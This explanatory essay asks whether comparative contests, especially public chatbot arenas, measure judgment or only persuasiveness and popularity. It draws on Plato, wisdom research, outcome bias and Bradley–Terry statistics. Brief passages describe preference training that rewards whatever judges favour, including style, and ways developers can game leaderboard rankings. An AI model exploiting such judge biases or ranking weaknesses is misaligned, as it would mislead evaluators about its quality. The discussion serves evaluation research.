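# Can comparative tournaments measure judgment rather than persuasiveness or popularity?

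## How contests rank people and AI models

A comparative tournament, or contest, is any procedure that ranks competitors by comparing them with one another. Both the competitors and the judges can be people or AI models. Debaters and forecasters compete this way, and since 2023 members of the public have ranked chatbots by reading two anonymous answers and voting for the better one. People often treat the winners as good advisers, which assumes that the contest rewards judgment. Judgment here means, roughly, the ability to choose or advise well under uncertainty when several values are at stake.

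Doubts about the assumption go back at least to Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925). Socrates imagines a cook and a doctor competing before a jury of boys over which of them understands wholesome and harmful food, and says the doctor would starve to death. He calls cookery a kind of flattery that passes for medicine and offers whatever is most pleasant at the moment. Later in the dialogue, the cook prosecutes the doctor before a jury of children. He tells them that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them drink bitter draughts, while he has always given them nice things. The doctor could truthfully answer only that he did it all for their health, and the jury would shout him down. Socrates expects to fare no better before an Athenian court.

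Plato's boys are asked the right question, which is who understands food, but they can judge only by taste. In the trial the cook also makes a speech, so the doctor loses partly because the cook is persuasive. Readers know who ought to win only because Plato stipulates it, and a real jury has no such help. One could at least check medical advice by waiting to see which boys stay healthy. Waiting settles much less for many other decisions, such as whether to leave a job or how to divide an inheritance, because nobody sees how the alternative would have gone and people disagree about what counts as going well. To interpret any contest, then, we need to know what its winners have more of than its losers, and how strongly that quality correlates with good judgment.

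### Four formats

Public voting arenas rank language models, the text-producing AI systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The best-known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes. In the years studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the visitor could prefer either answer, declare a tie or reject both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Arena uses the wins and losses to compute a Bradley–Terry score for each model, fitted so that the differences between scores predict which model wins. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the public list, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

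In a debate tournament, two people or teams argue opposite sides of a motion. The organisers usually assign the sides, so debaters may have to defend a view they think is false. A judge or small panel names a winner and often gives each speaker points. Wins decide the ranking, speaker points break ties, and the top teams may go on to knockout rounds. Researchers have adapted this format for AI by having two models argue for different answers to a question while a person or another model decides between them. If the researchers know the right answer and the judge does not, they can count how often the judge chooses it.

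Unlike the other formats, forecasting competitions score answers against real events, so nobody has to judge their quality. Competitors state probabilities for events that have not yet happened, such as a central bank raising interest rates before a given date. The organisers record each forecast and, once the outcome is known, use a scoring rule to convert the probability and the outcome into points. They then rank competitors by total or average score. Someone still has to write the questions and decide whether an event met the wording.

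In an expert panel, people with relevant training judge how several advisers, human or artificial, respond to the same case, such as a patient's question or a letter about a family quarrel. Ideally, the judges don't know who wrote each response. They either compare the responses directly or score each one for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and the panel's average determines the ranking. The procedure can be much like an arena's, except that the organisers choose the judges for their knowledge.

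### Comparing instead of grading

Someone has to judge the quality of an essay, a piece of advice or a reply to an open question, whereas a teacher can mark arithmetic against a list of correct answers without a contest. The case for contests rests largely on the idea that people can say which of two things is better more easily, or at least more consistently, than they can give one a score.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied the mathematics in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different occasions may reverse their verdict. Each sample's perceived quality varies around a typical value, so two samples of nearly equal quality will each win some comparisons, while a far better one will win almost every time. The share of wins therefore gives the distance between their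 typical values, without judges having to score either sample. In the simplest version of the law, every sample's perceived quality varies independently and by the same amount. A sample that wins half of its comparisons with another is then level with it, one that wins about 76% is one unit higher, and one that wins about 92% is two units higher, where the unit is the standard deviation of a sample's perceived quality.

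Schools now use the approach on a large scale, under the name comparative judgment. Teachers or examiners compare essays two at a time and pick the better one by overall impression, and software turns the choices into a scale. One company that runs such assessments had assessed nearly two million pieces of writing this way in six years, according to No More Marking's *Comparative Judgement compared with traditional writing assessments*.

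The claim that comparing is easier than grading is less settled than its advocates tend to suggest. Thurstone did not argue for it, and *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) reports only that relative judgments are "sometimes considered" easier. There is better evidence, from Arena, that people's preferences between two answers are steadier over time than their standards for an acceptable answer. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. The share of votes that rejected both answers as bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs of models that met often in both years. It also rose within individual voters over time, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the trend. Among the votes that picked a winner,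 however, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

The drawback of this steadiness is that a ranking doesn't show how good the entrants are. A contest between two cooks has a winner even if both cook badly. In *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, a survey of AI competitions and benchmarks, Cohn cites the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's principle that a prize winner should have to meet an absolute standard, not just be the best entrant. Arena tries to recover some of the missing information by letting voters reject both answers, but that is the part of the vote that drifted.

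### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated (California State Personnel Board, *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*). In comparative judgment, it depends heavily on the number of comparisons. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) pooled 49 assessments and found that, on a scale where 1 would mean no measurement error, reliability reaches 0.70 with 10 to 14 comparisons for each piece of work and 0.90 with 26 to 37.

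The professional standards for testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, the same ranking can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

Suppose that a panel of teachers ranks a hundred history essays and that every teacher unknowingly prefers neater handwriting. A second panel with the same habit would reproduce the ranking almost exactly, so its reliability would be close to perfect. The ranking would be an excellent measure of penmanship, which is one of the things Thurstone wanted to scale, but useless as a measure of historical understanding. A larger panel wouldn't help, because adding judges averages out their individual biases but not the ones they share.

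The example exaggerates a real effect. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) combined nine experiments in which teachers or trainee teachers graded the same text, or in one case texts of similar quality, in good and in poor handwriting. Most of the graders were supposed to be assessing content. The less legible versions scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on average. For school pupils the gap was a full standard deviation, enough to drop an average paper to between the 10th and 22nd percentiles.

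Superficial features can also affect comparisons by experienced judges. Chambers and Cunningham tested this with ten examiners, who ranked scripts from a physical education exam four at a time, with a reliability of 0.8. Volunteers had recopied ten hard-to-read scripts word for word in clearer handwriting. The clear copies came out the equivalent of 4.65 marks higher on a 60-mark exam, although with so few scripts the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Part of this effect may be legitimate, because examiners cannot credit an answer they cannot read. But legibility does not explain why scripts fell by about 5.2 marks (p = 0.026) when the researchers replaced some wrong answers with blanks, since both earn nothing. Tidying up crossings-out or correcting the spelling made little difference. These examiners therefore responded to some superficial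 features but not others, and the reliability figure does not show which.

No More Marking argues that handwriting is a bigger problem in traditional marking, where only one teacher sees each script. That is plausible when the problem is one teacher's personal dislike of messy handwriting, but the company has a commercial interest in the claim. In its own comparison of 60 Australian pupils, however, six did markedly worse on handwritten essays that teachers had compared than on typed essays in the national test, and the company thinks handwriting may have played a part for three of them.

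Some defenders of comparative judgment argue that a ranking by experts is valid by its nature, because good work simply is what experts collectively recognise as good. This would be especially convenient for judging advice, which has no answer key. Kelly and colleagues objected in 2022 that nobody says clearly who counts as an expert, that school pupils sometimes produce much the same rankings as experts, and that organisers often remove judges who disagree with the rest. Replying to the critique, researchers at Loughborough University largely agreed that this "intrinsic validity" would be a weak basis for significant educational reforms. The handwriting experiment suggests a simpler objection, which is that what experts prefer on the day can differ from what they would count as good on reflection. Two of the examiners said they had tried to ignore handwriting, so they evidently did not think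 neatness was part of quality, but the panel's ranking seems to have shifted with it anyway.

Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what the judges are to compare. Arena largely leaves that to voters, inviting them in *How It Works* to decide which answer "best fits your needs". This matches the founders' aim. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) presented the platform in *Chatbot Arena* as a way to evaluate models by human preference, and a conference poster by Chiang and colleagues calls human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". The ranking needs little defence as a measure of satisfaction, but reading it as a measure of judgment requires further evidence. The founders' paper reports good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters, which is some evidence, but two groups can also agree because they share a weakness.

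### Votes as training data

Developers also use people's choices between answers to train new models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common stage in building a chatbot, they collect preference data, or records of which answer people chose from two or more. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. The language model learns to produce whatever the judges reward, including features they reward unintentionally.

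Chen and colleagues point out that leaderboards and training use the same kind of comparison. In Arena's case they also share some data, because Arena passes some of its users' feedback to model developers. When it was called LMArena, it told users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Arena's rules also let a developer enter several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and see the results privately before deciding which of them to publish.

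## What good judgment is and what it is confused with

Practical wisdom includes judgment, the ability to choose or advise well under uncertainty, but also knowing which aims are worth pursuing and what a particular situation calls for. Philosophers and psychologists who write about wisdom would mostly accept this. They disagree about whether a wise person has to be morally good, how much knowledge wisdom requires, and whether anyone can detect it by listening to a person talk. These disagreements matter to contest organisers, who need some view of what good judgment looks like to check whether a ranking tracks it.

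### Accounts of practical wisdom

The oldest account of good judgment still in use is Aristotle's. *Nicomachean Ethics* describes phronesis, usually translated as practical wisdom, as a true and reasoned capacity to act on what is good or bad for people. Someone who has it deliberates well about what makes for a good life as a whole, not only about health or strength. It requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, which is why Aristotle thinks young people can be excellent geometers but not practically wise.

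Aristotle also separates practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one sets, good or bad. He thinks practical wisdom requires good character, because wickedness distorts a person's sense of which goals are worth pursuing. If he is right, a contest that gives every competitor the same goal and scores how well they reach it measures cleverness.

Psychologists at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin turned wisdom into something they could score. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, define it as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. In their studies, people think aloud about a stranger's problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters then mark the transcript on a seven-point scale for each of five criteria:

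- factual knowledge about life, including human nature, relationships and social norms
- procedural knowledge, such as ways of giving advice, weighing goals and handling conflicts
- lifespan contextualism, which means seeing the problem against the person's family, work, culture, past and future
- relativism of values, or acknowledging that people and societies have different priorities (without concluding that all values are equally good)
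- recognition and management of uncertainty.

The Berlin group generally calls a response wise only if it scores high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each. Few people meet that standard. Clinical psychologists, who deal largely with other people's life problems, scored higher than comparable professionals but averaged only 3.8.

A third account, the "common wisdom model", came out of a 2019 meeting of wisdom researchers in Toronto. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt, 2020) defines wisdom as "the morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Here it includes intellectual humility (knowing the limits of what one knows), considering other people's perspectives, balancing conflicting interests and looking at the wider context.

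The accounts differ most obviously over knowledge. Two of the five Berlin criteria concern what a person knows about life, whereas the common model is mainly about how a person thinks. A humble and open-minded twenty-year-old might do well by the common model, but Aristotle would say they haven't lived long enough. The Berlin data partly support him. Research on adolescents suggested that the main gains come between about 15 and 25. But among 533 people aged 20 to 89, average scores were flat from about 25 to 75, so decades of adult life did not make the typical person wiser.

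These accounts of wisdom also differ over the role of morality. Aristotle makes goodness a condition of wisdom. Baltes and Staudinger had expected good intentions to show up across all their criteria, and by 2000 they were considering making them more explicit. The common model includes moral grounding in its definition, but Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues report in *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking* (2021) that critics find this part vague and that Grossmann himself has called it "underspecified". Kristjánsson and his colleagues would rather update Aristotle's concept, partly because it explains why a wise person would be motivated to act.

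The other main complaint about the common model is that it neglects emotion. In *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, the psychologist Glück (2020) admits that after twenty years of studying wisdom she can give answers that would probably score as wise, but still yells and slams doors during family conflicts. She thinks the model describes wise reasoning well, but that behaving wisely also requires recognising and regulating one's feelings. She cites an experiment by Grossmann and Kross in which people reasoned less wisely about an imagined crisis of their own, such as a partner's infidelity, than about someone else's. Choosing well and advising well may therefore be partly separate abilities. This is acceptable in a contest between advisers, because they deal with other people's problems, but it is a reason not to assume that the winner runs their own life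 sensibly.

Ranking competitors by wisdom also assumes that wisdom is a fairly stable quality that some people have more of than others. *Wisdom Reconsidered*, by Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, points out that much of the field relies on this assumption but has largely left it untested.

### What people mistake for judgment

Intelligence is the most tempting substitute for good judgment because tests for it already exist. Aristotle's counterexamples are Thales and Anaxagoras, philosophers who knew remarkable and difficult things but were said to be ignorant of their own advantage. In a Berlin study, researchers used 33 measures of intelligence, personality and thinking style to predict wisdom scores. Intelligence explained only 2% of the variance in those scores beyond what the other measures explained. Intelligence overlaps with some of those measures, so this result does not make it irrelevant,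 but the wisdom scores were clearly not just a measure of intelligence.

A person can have knowledge without good judgment, as in Aristotle's example of someone who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light. A modern version would be a pharmacist who knows every interaction of a drug and recommends six doses a day to a forgetful patient who lives alone.

Accuracy about facts and probabilities is closer to judgment, since nobody can advise well while being wrong about most things, but it is not enough. A doctor might correctly estimate that an operation will probably give a patient two more years, and urge it on someone who would much rather spend the coming summer at home than in hospital. That advice is poor because the doctor has not asked what the patient wants the time for.

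A surgeon can make excellent decisions about when to operate but explain them so badly that patients choose a more persuasive colleague. Persuasiveness is the power to move a judge towards a position, whether or not it is right. Popularity is being preferred by many judges for whatever reason, and it doesn't require changing anyone's mind. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for every cold may attract many patients by giving them what they came for.

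Good judgment can also be confused with luck. An investor who borrows heavily to buy shares in a single company may get rich, and people may then trust the investor's judgment. Aristotle observed that a person can arrive at the right action through a false premise, and he did not call that deliberating well. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, a collection of judges' comments, the philosopher David Manley similarly argues that following an inherited practice without asking where it came from or whether it still applies is often very unwise, even when it happens to work.

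These cases prove only that the qualities are distinct. Smart, knowledgeable or persuasive people might still have better judgment on average, and it takes evidence to establish how strongly each quality correlates with judgment. Luck, by contrast, should even out over enough comparable decisions, but many contests and most lives do not contain that many.

### Outcome or process

Assessing the thinking behind a decision, and ignoring the result, is one way to keep luck out of the score. Decision analysts tend to favour this. They see a decision under uncertainty as a bet, whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether other people can evaluate decisions this way.

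In their first experiment, twenty students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students read two versions of the case, well separated in the questionnaire, and rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died from it. Across all the matched cases, ratings were 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect the ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also rated decisions higher when they succeeded.

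Participants reading medical stories might suspect that the physician missed something, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with monetary gambles. A fair roulette wheel settled the result, and the forty participants knew everything the gambler knew. In one case, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3), although he received $200 either way.

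These samples were small, but a larger replication found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Only 44 participants said they should not take the outcome into account, whereas nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked had said so. Some of the online participants may have taken "the outcome" to include the results the operation might have had, which should count. But many people may not share the decision analysts' principle. The 44 who accepted it also showed the bias.

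Outcomes can still be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is a reason for suspicion when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Their experiments remove this reason by giving participants all the relevant information, which evaluators outside the laboratory seldom have.

The main objection to scoring the process is that evaluators see only an account of it, usually from the person they are evaluating, and people can learn to give good accounts. A competitor who knows the Berlin criteria can mention uncertainty, other people's values and the wider context in every answer, whether or not any of these affected the recommendation. Glück's remark about her own answers suggests that this is not hard for an expert. A process score may then reward people who sound careful, and it will penalise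 a terse adviser who considered the same things without saying so.

The Berlin group also addressed the worry that psychologists score well only because psychologists wrote the criteria. They compared clinical psychologists with 21 public figures, none of them psychologists, whom a panel of non-psychologists had nominated as wise. The nominees did at least as well. This result eases the worry about professional bias, but it is less reassuring about whether the criteria reward careful talk, since people may well get a reputation for wisdom by talking carefully. In 2000, Baltes and Staudinger said that there was no relevant evidence on whether people who excel at the group's tasks manage their own lives better.

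Results are more informative when there are many similar decisions with clear outcomes, as there are for a weather forecaster. The reasoning is a better guide to a single decision whose circumstances the evaluator knows well. Decisions such as whether to emigrate are hard to judge either way, because a person makes them once or twice, for reasons that an outsider only partly understands.

### The sceptical argument about judges

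Scoring the process also requires somebody who can tell good reasoning from bad. A sceptic can turn this requirement into an argument against contests of judgment in general:

1. A contest needs a judge.
2. A judge can reward only what the judge can recognise.
3. Recognising good judgment takes good judgment.
4. So a contest measures, at most, the judge's own judgment.

The first premise is too strong. Events settle a forecasting competition, and confirming that a central bank raised interest rates takes much less judgment than predicting it. The premise does hold for advice about a family quarrel, which no event will settle.

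The second premise is false if it means that judges reward only what they notice and intend to reward. The examiners who gave higher marks to neatly copied scripts rewarded neatness without meaning to. People can also reward skill they cannot recognise, as when a patient who cannot assess surgery chooses the surgeon whom other surgeons choose for their own families. Such indirect signs work until competitors aim at the sign instead of the skill, which a contest with prizes encourages them to do.

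Glück supports the third premise. She writes that we can define an intelligent solution to a problem, but that with wisdom it feels as if we would need a lot of it ourselves to know what a wise solution is. Bradford Saad, a philosopher and one of the judges in the AI Impacts contest, gives a small example. Saad knew enough about the online "rationalist" community to see that many of the interesting ideas in a prize-winning essay were already familiar there. Saad suspected that a reader without this background would have significantly overrated the essay's originality, and would presumably not have realized the mistake.

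Baltes and Staudinger list among wisdom's traditional properties that it is hard to achieve but "easily recognized when manifested". They drew this from a survey of philosophical and cultural history, so it is evidence of what people have believed about wisdom, not of how well they recognise it. The Berlin group's experience with raters is more useful. After some training, many people agree closely about which responses are wise. But raters who have learned the same manual would agree even if the manual were wrong, so their agreement shows that the ratings are reliable but doesn't establish that they are valid.

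Aristotle offers a better reason to doubt the third premise. He distinguishes practical wisdom, which settles what to do, from "understanding", which only judges what someone else says about such matters. A person could plausibly have understanding without practical wisdom, because checking an idea is often easier than having it. Someone deciding whether to resign may not think of asking for six months' unpaid leave, but may see at once that it is the better option when someone suggests it. Aristotle adds, however, that people usually credit the same individuals with both qualities. His view of character also implies that checking gets harder when the disagreement is about ends. A judge who cares only about money can compare two plans for making it, but is badly placed to assess an adviser who says that the client already has enough. The premise is therefore more convincing for ends than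 for means.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. They imply only that a judge needs some good judgment, which may be less than the competitors have. Teachers regularly pick out pupils who will surpass them. A contest can also use many judges. If 101 judges each identify the better of two advisers 60% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, however, and judges who are all misled by the same confident manner do not have it.

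Judges with limited judgment can separate bad advisers from decent ones, but at some point they can't tell a good adviser from a better one. If the rules still require them to name a winner, they will choose on some other basis, such as the adviser's manner or the length of the answer. If this is right, a ranking is least trustworthy near the top, where people look for the best adviser.

### Plato's appeal to the future

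Plato discusses a more radical form of scepticism in the *Theaetetus*. The sophist Protagoras held that each person is the measure of what is true for them, which would mean that nobody's judgment is better than anybody else's. Socrates replies (177c–179b) that this cannot be right about the future. If a man expects to get a fever and his doctor expects that he won't, they can't both be right, and the doctor's opinion is worth more. Likewise, a vine-grower can predict better than a musician how sweet a wine will be, and a cook can predict better than a guest how much the guest will enjoy a dinner that is still being prepared.

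This reply avoids the third premise because whoever decides the contest afterwards does not need the doctor's expertise. By the end of the week, even the patient knows whether there was a fever. Forecasting competitions also depend on outcomes that people can check without the forecaster's expertise.

The reply is weaker for Socrates' first case, a city making laws. He says lawmakers aim at what will be beneficial and often miss. But the benefit of a law is as hard to observe as the benefit of leaving a job. Citizens judging a single law also have to allow for luck, and the outcome-bias experiments suggest they will do this badly. Later events can show whether the predictions in a piece of advice were right, for instance that a new job will mean working most weekends, but not how much a free weekend should matter to the person taking the job.

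Somebody also has to choose what competitors should predict. In Socrates' last example, Protagoras would foresee better than an amateur which arguments will persuade a court. This is a real skill with a clear test, and so is a cook's ability to foresee what guests will enjoy. The cook who beat the doctor before a jury of children in the *Gorgias* would probably also win a forecasting contest on that subject.

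## What a ranking built from pairwise votes measures

In a public voting arena, no later event shows which of two answers was better, so the ranking depends only on the votes and the formula that turns them into scores. The formula can rank the worse answerer first, and confidence in that result can increase as votes come in. It can also rank a competitor below an opponent that the competitor beats head to head.

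### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the strengths matters. Equal competitors each win half the time, a competitor with a lead of 1 wins 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins 88%. The idea is close to Thurstone's, with a slightly different curve.

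The difference a − b is also the natural logarithm of A's odds of beating B, or "log-odds". Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so the scores can be used to predict results between pairs that have never met. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. This lets an arena rank hundreds of language models without testing every pair thoroughly, but it relies on the strong assumption that odds multiply in this way.

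Nobody observes the strengths directly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes, taken together, most probable. This is a logistic regression whose only inputs are which two competitors met and who won. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to how often the platform picks that pair, which makes every pair count equally.

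Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. One unit of log-odds is therefore about 174 points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. LMArena calls this rescaling "purely cosmetic". The Elo method itself updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because their skill changes. LMArena used this method at first, then switched to fitting all the votes at once.

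### When voters reward style

Suppose that the log-odds of a vote for one answer over another equal the difference in their quality plus 0.8 times the difference in their style. Answerer A has quality 0 and style 1, which might mean neat headings and a warm tone. Answerer B has quality 0.5 and style 0. If voters cared only about quality, A would win 38% of the votes and trail by 87 points. With style included, A's total is 0.8 and B's is 0.5, so A wins 57% of the votes and leads by about 52 points despite its lower quality.

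Collecting more votes does not correct this error. After 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for A's lead would typically run from about −17 to 121 points, too wide to establish that A was ahead. After 1,000 votes it would run from 30 to 74, and after 10,000 from 45 to 59. The interval narrows around 52, but the true difference in quality is −87. Arena publishes a confidence interval for each score and, as LMArena explains, uses the intervals to calculate the best and worst rank each model could have. Those ranges account for chance in which votes came in, but not for a taste that the voters share.

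The intervals also don't measure how much a ranking depends on a few particular votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes whose removal would most change the order, and found that the top of Arena's ranking was very sensitive to removing a small fraction of the votes.

The standard way to correct for style bias is to add style to the regression as another input with its own coefficient. This works only if style varies among a competitor's own answers. If A's answers always have style 1 and B's always have style 0, only the combined lead of 0.3 can be estimated from the votes, and no calculation can divide it between style and quality. Suppose instead that A sometimes answers plainly, and that its plain answers win 38% of the time against B and its decorated ones 57%. In log-odds,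 these rates are −0.5 and 0.3, so decoration adds 0.8. The regression subtracts that amount and correctly places A 87 points behind B.

Arena has used this method since 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes a first version with four style features: length, headings, bold text and lists. This version divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 words against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520.

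The correction depends on two conditions. First, someone must have measured the feature that sways voters. If A wins votes through flattery and the regression controls only for headings, most of A's undeserved lead will probably survive. Arena's first version of the correction left out emoji and tone, and the ranking changed again when LMArena added them.

The second condition is that the feature is not itself a sign of quality. Suppose A's decorated answers are also better than its plain ones, because the headings come with worked steps. The decorated answers have quality 0, as before, but the plain ones have quality −0.3. The plain answers now trail B by 0.8, the decorated ones still lead by 0.3, and the regression attributes the whole difference of 1.1 to style. It places A 139 points behind B, although A's decorated answers are only 87 points worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge this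 problem. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, may make an answer both longer and more accurate. They say randomised trials would be needed to separate the two.

A trial could measure how much a warm tone changes votes, but we couldn't use it to decide whether the score should include that effect, because warmth may be part of good advice for a frightened patient. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a distortion is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

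The example assumes that style favours the worse answerer and outweighs the difference in quality. Neither has to be true in practice, and some evidence suggests that a ranking can be roughly right even when the judges respond to style. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had AI judges choose between the answers of 10 to 27 language models on five sets of questions with known answers, then compared the Bradley–Terry ranking with a ranking by accuracy. On four of the five sets, the two rankings ordered only 6–9% of pairs of models differently. In about 60% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and in those the judges relied on superficial cues. Even so, correcting for style made little difference to the ranking.

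This is good news for contests on factual questions. The implications for advice are less clear, because there is no accuracy ranking for answers about whether to leave a job. The judges were also language models, and the public may have different weaknesses as judges.

### One number for voters who disagree

If A wins 60% of its votes against B, every voter may find the two close and pick A six times out of ten, or 60% of voters may always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. Thurstone had something like the first case in mind when he wrote about judges who reverse their own verdicts. The Bradley–Terry score is the same in both cases, but in the second, its ranking is wrong for the 40% of voters who prefer B.

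*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more elaborate example with six models, a to f. In one electorate, 60% of voters rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in exactly the reverse order. In another, ten equal groups have more mixed opinions, chosen so that every head-to-head result is the same as in the first electorate. Both electorates therefore produce the same ranking, with a, b and c on top. Those three include every voter's favourite in the second electorate, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of voters like least.

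They suggest a test for such cases. A ranking fails if more than 1/k of the voters prefer the same model outside the top k to every model in it. The first electorate's ranking fails for k = 3 because 40% of the voters, more than a third, prefer f to all of the top three. To detect this, a platform has to ask each person to compare several models, because single votes from different people cannot distinguish the two electorates.

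*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) fitted a separate ranking for each of 115 frequent Arena voters. These personal Bradley–Terry rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is weak evidence that the public ranking is nearly useless to a typical voter, because these people had submitted only 59 different queries each on average, for about 20 models, and a ranking fitted to so few votes would be very noisy even if everyone had identical tastes. Elo ratings computed from the same votes gave a correlation of 0.43, which also suggests that the method accounts for much of the apparent disagreement. The study makes it plausible that voters differ, but doesn't establish by how much.

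Votes also don't record how much is at stake for each voter. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American school pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that when an answer mentions the grant, 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit in wasted time and the other 20% each gain fifty. The answer loses 80% of the votes, even though the average gain is 9.2 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

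### How the result depends on the rivals

When voters disagree, a competitor's rank can also depend on who else has entered. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough votes spread evenly over all the pairs, Bradley–Terry scores put competitors in the same order as the Borda count. This voting rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it, which amounts to ranking candidates by their average share of wins against all the others. The orders match because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each competitor's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, a competitor with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

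Suppose 60% of voters rank three advisers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of votes each adviser wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each rival head to head, but fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes puts B first, about 53 points above A, because every voter prefers B to C. The scores imply that B would win 58% of its direct comparisons with A, but it actually wins 40%. If C withdraws, only the votes between A and B remain, and A leads by 70 points, even though no voter has changed their mind about either of them.

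B's victory is defensible because 40% of the voters rank A last and none rank B last, so B may be the safer recommendation for a stranger. It is much harder to defend the claim that A becomes the better adviser when C leaves the tournament.

Arena's votes seem to be more consistent than this. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the one-score assumption on 1.8 million of them by comparing the direct results between two models with those implied by their records against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the two agreed almost perfectly on average. They agreed less well for close relatives. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their records against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The paper's explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few respects, which leaves voters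 less to disagree about. A developer comparing a new version with the old one will therefore tend to see too small a gap on the leaderboard. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order.

A model's rank can still depend on which rivals are included when scores are close. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) removed one family of models at a time from about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models. The presence of a single family, such as Anthropic's Claude models, could move another model up or down by one to four places relative to the rest. Removing the same number of votes at random also moved models, so part of this was chance, but for some families the effect was larger than chance could explain. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that duplicate entries can affect a Bradley–Terry ranking even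 when all voters share the same preferences.

### Strategic behaviour

Voting theorists have long known that people can manipulate the Borda count, and Fleisig and colleagues suspected that AI leaderboards share this weakness. Using the same 100,000 votes, they found that in the most extreme cases, individual strategies could raise a model by 15 or 20 places, and a combination of two could raise it by 45. One of the strategies typically raised a model by one to seven places, and models near the very top were often harder to move.

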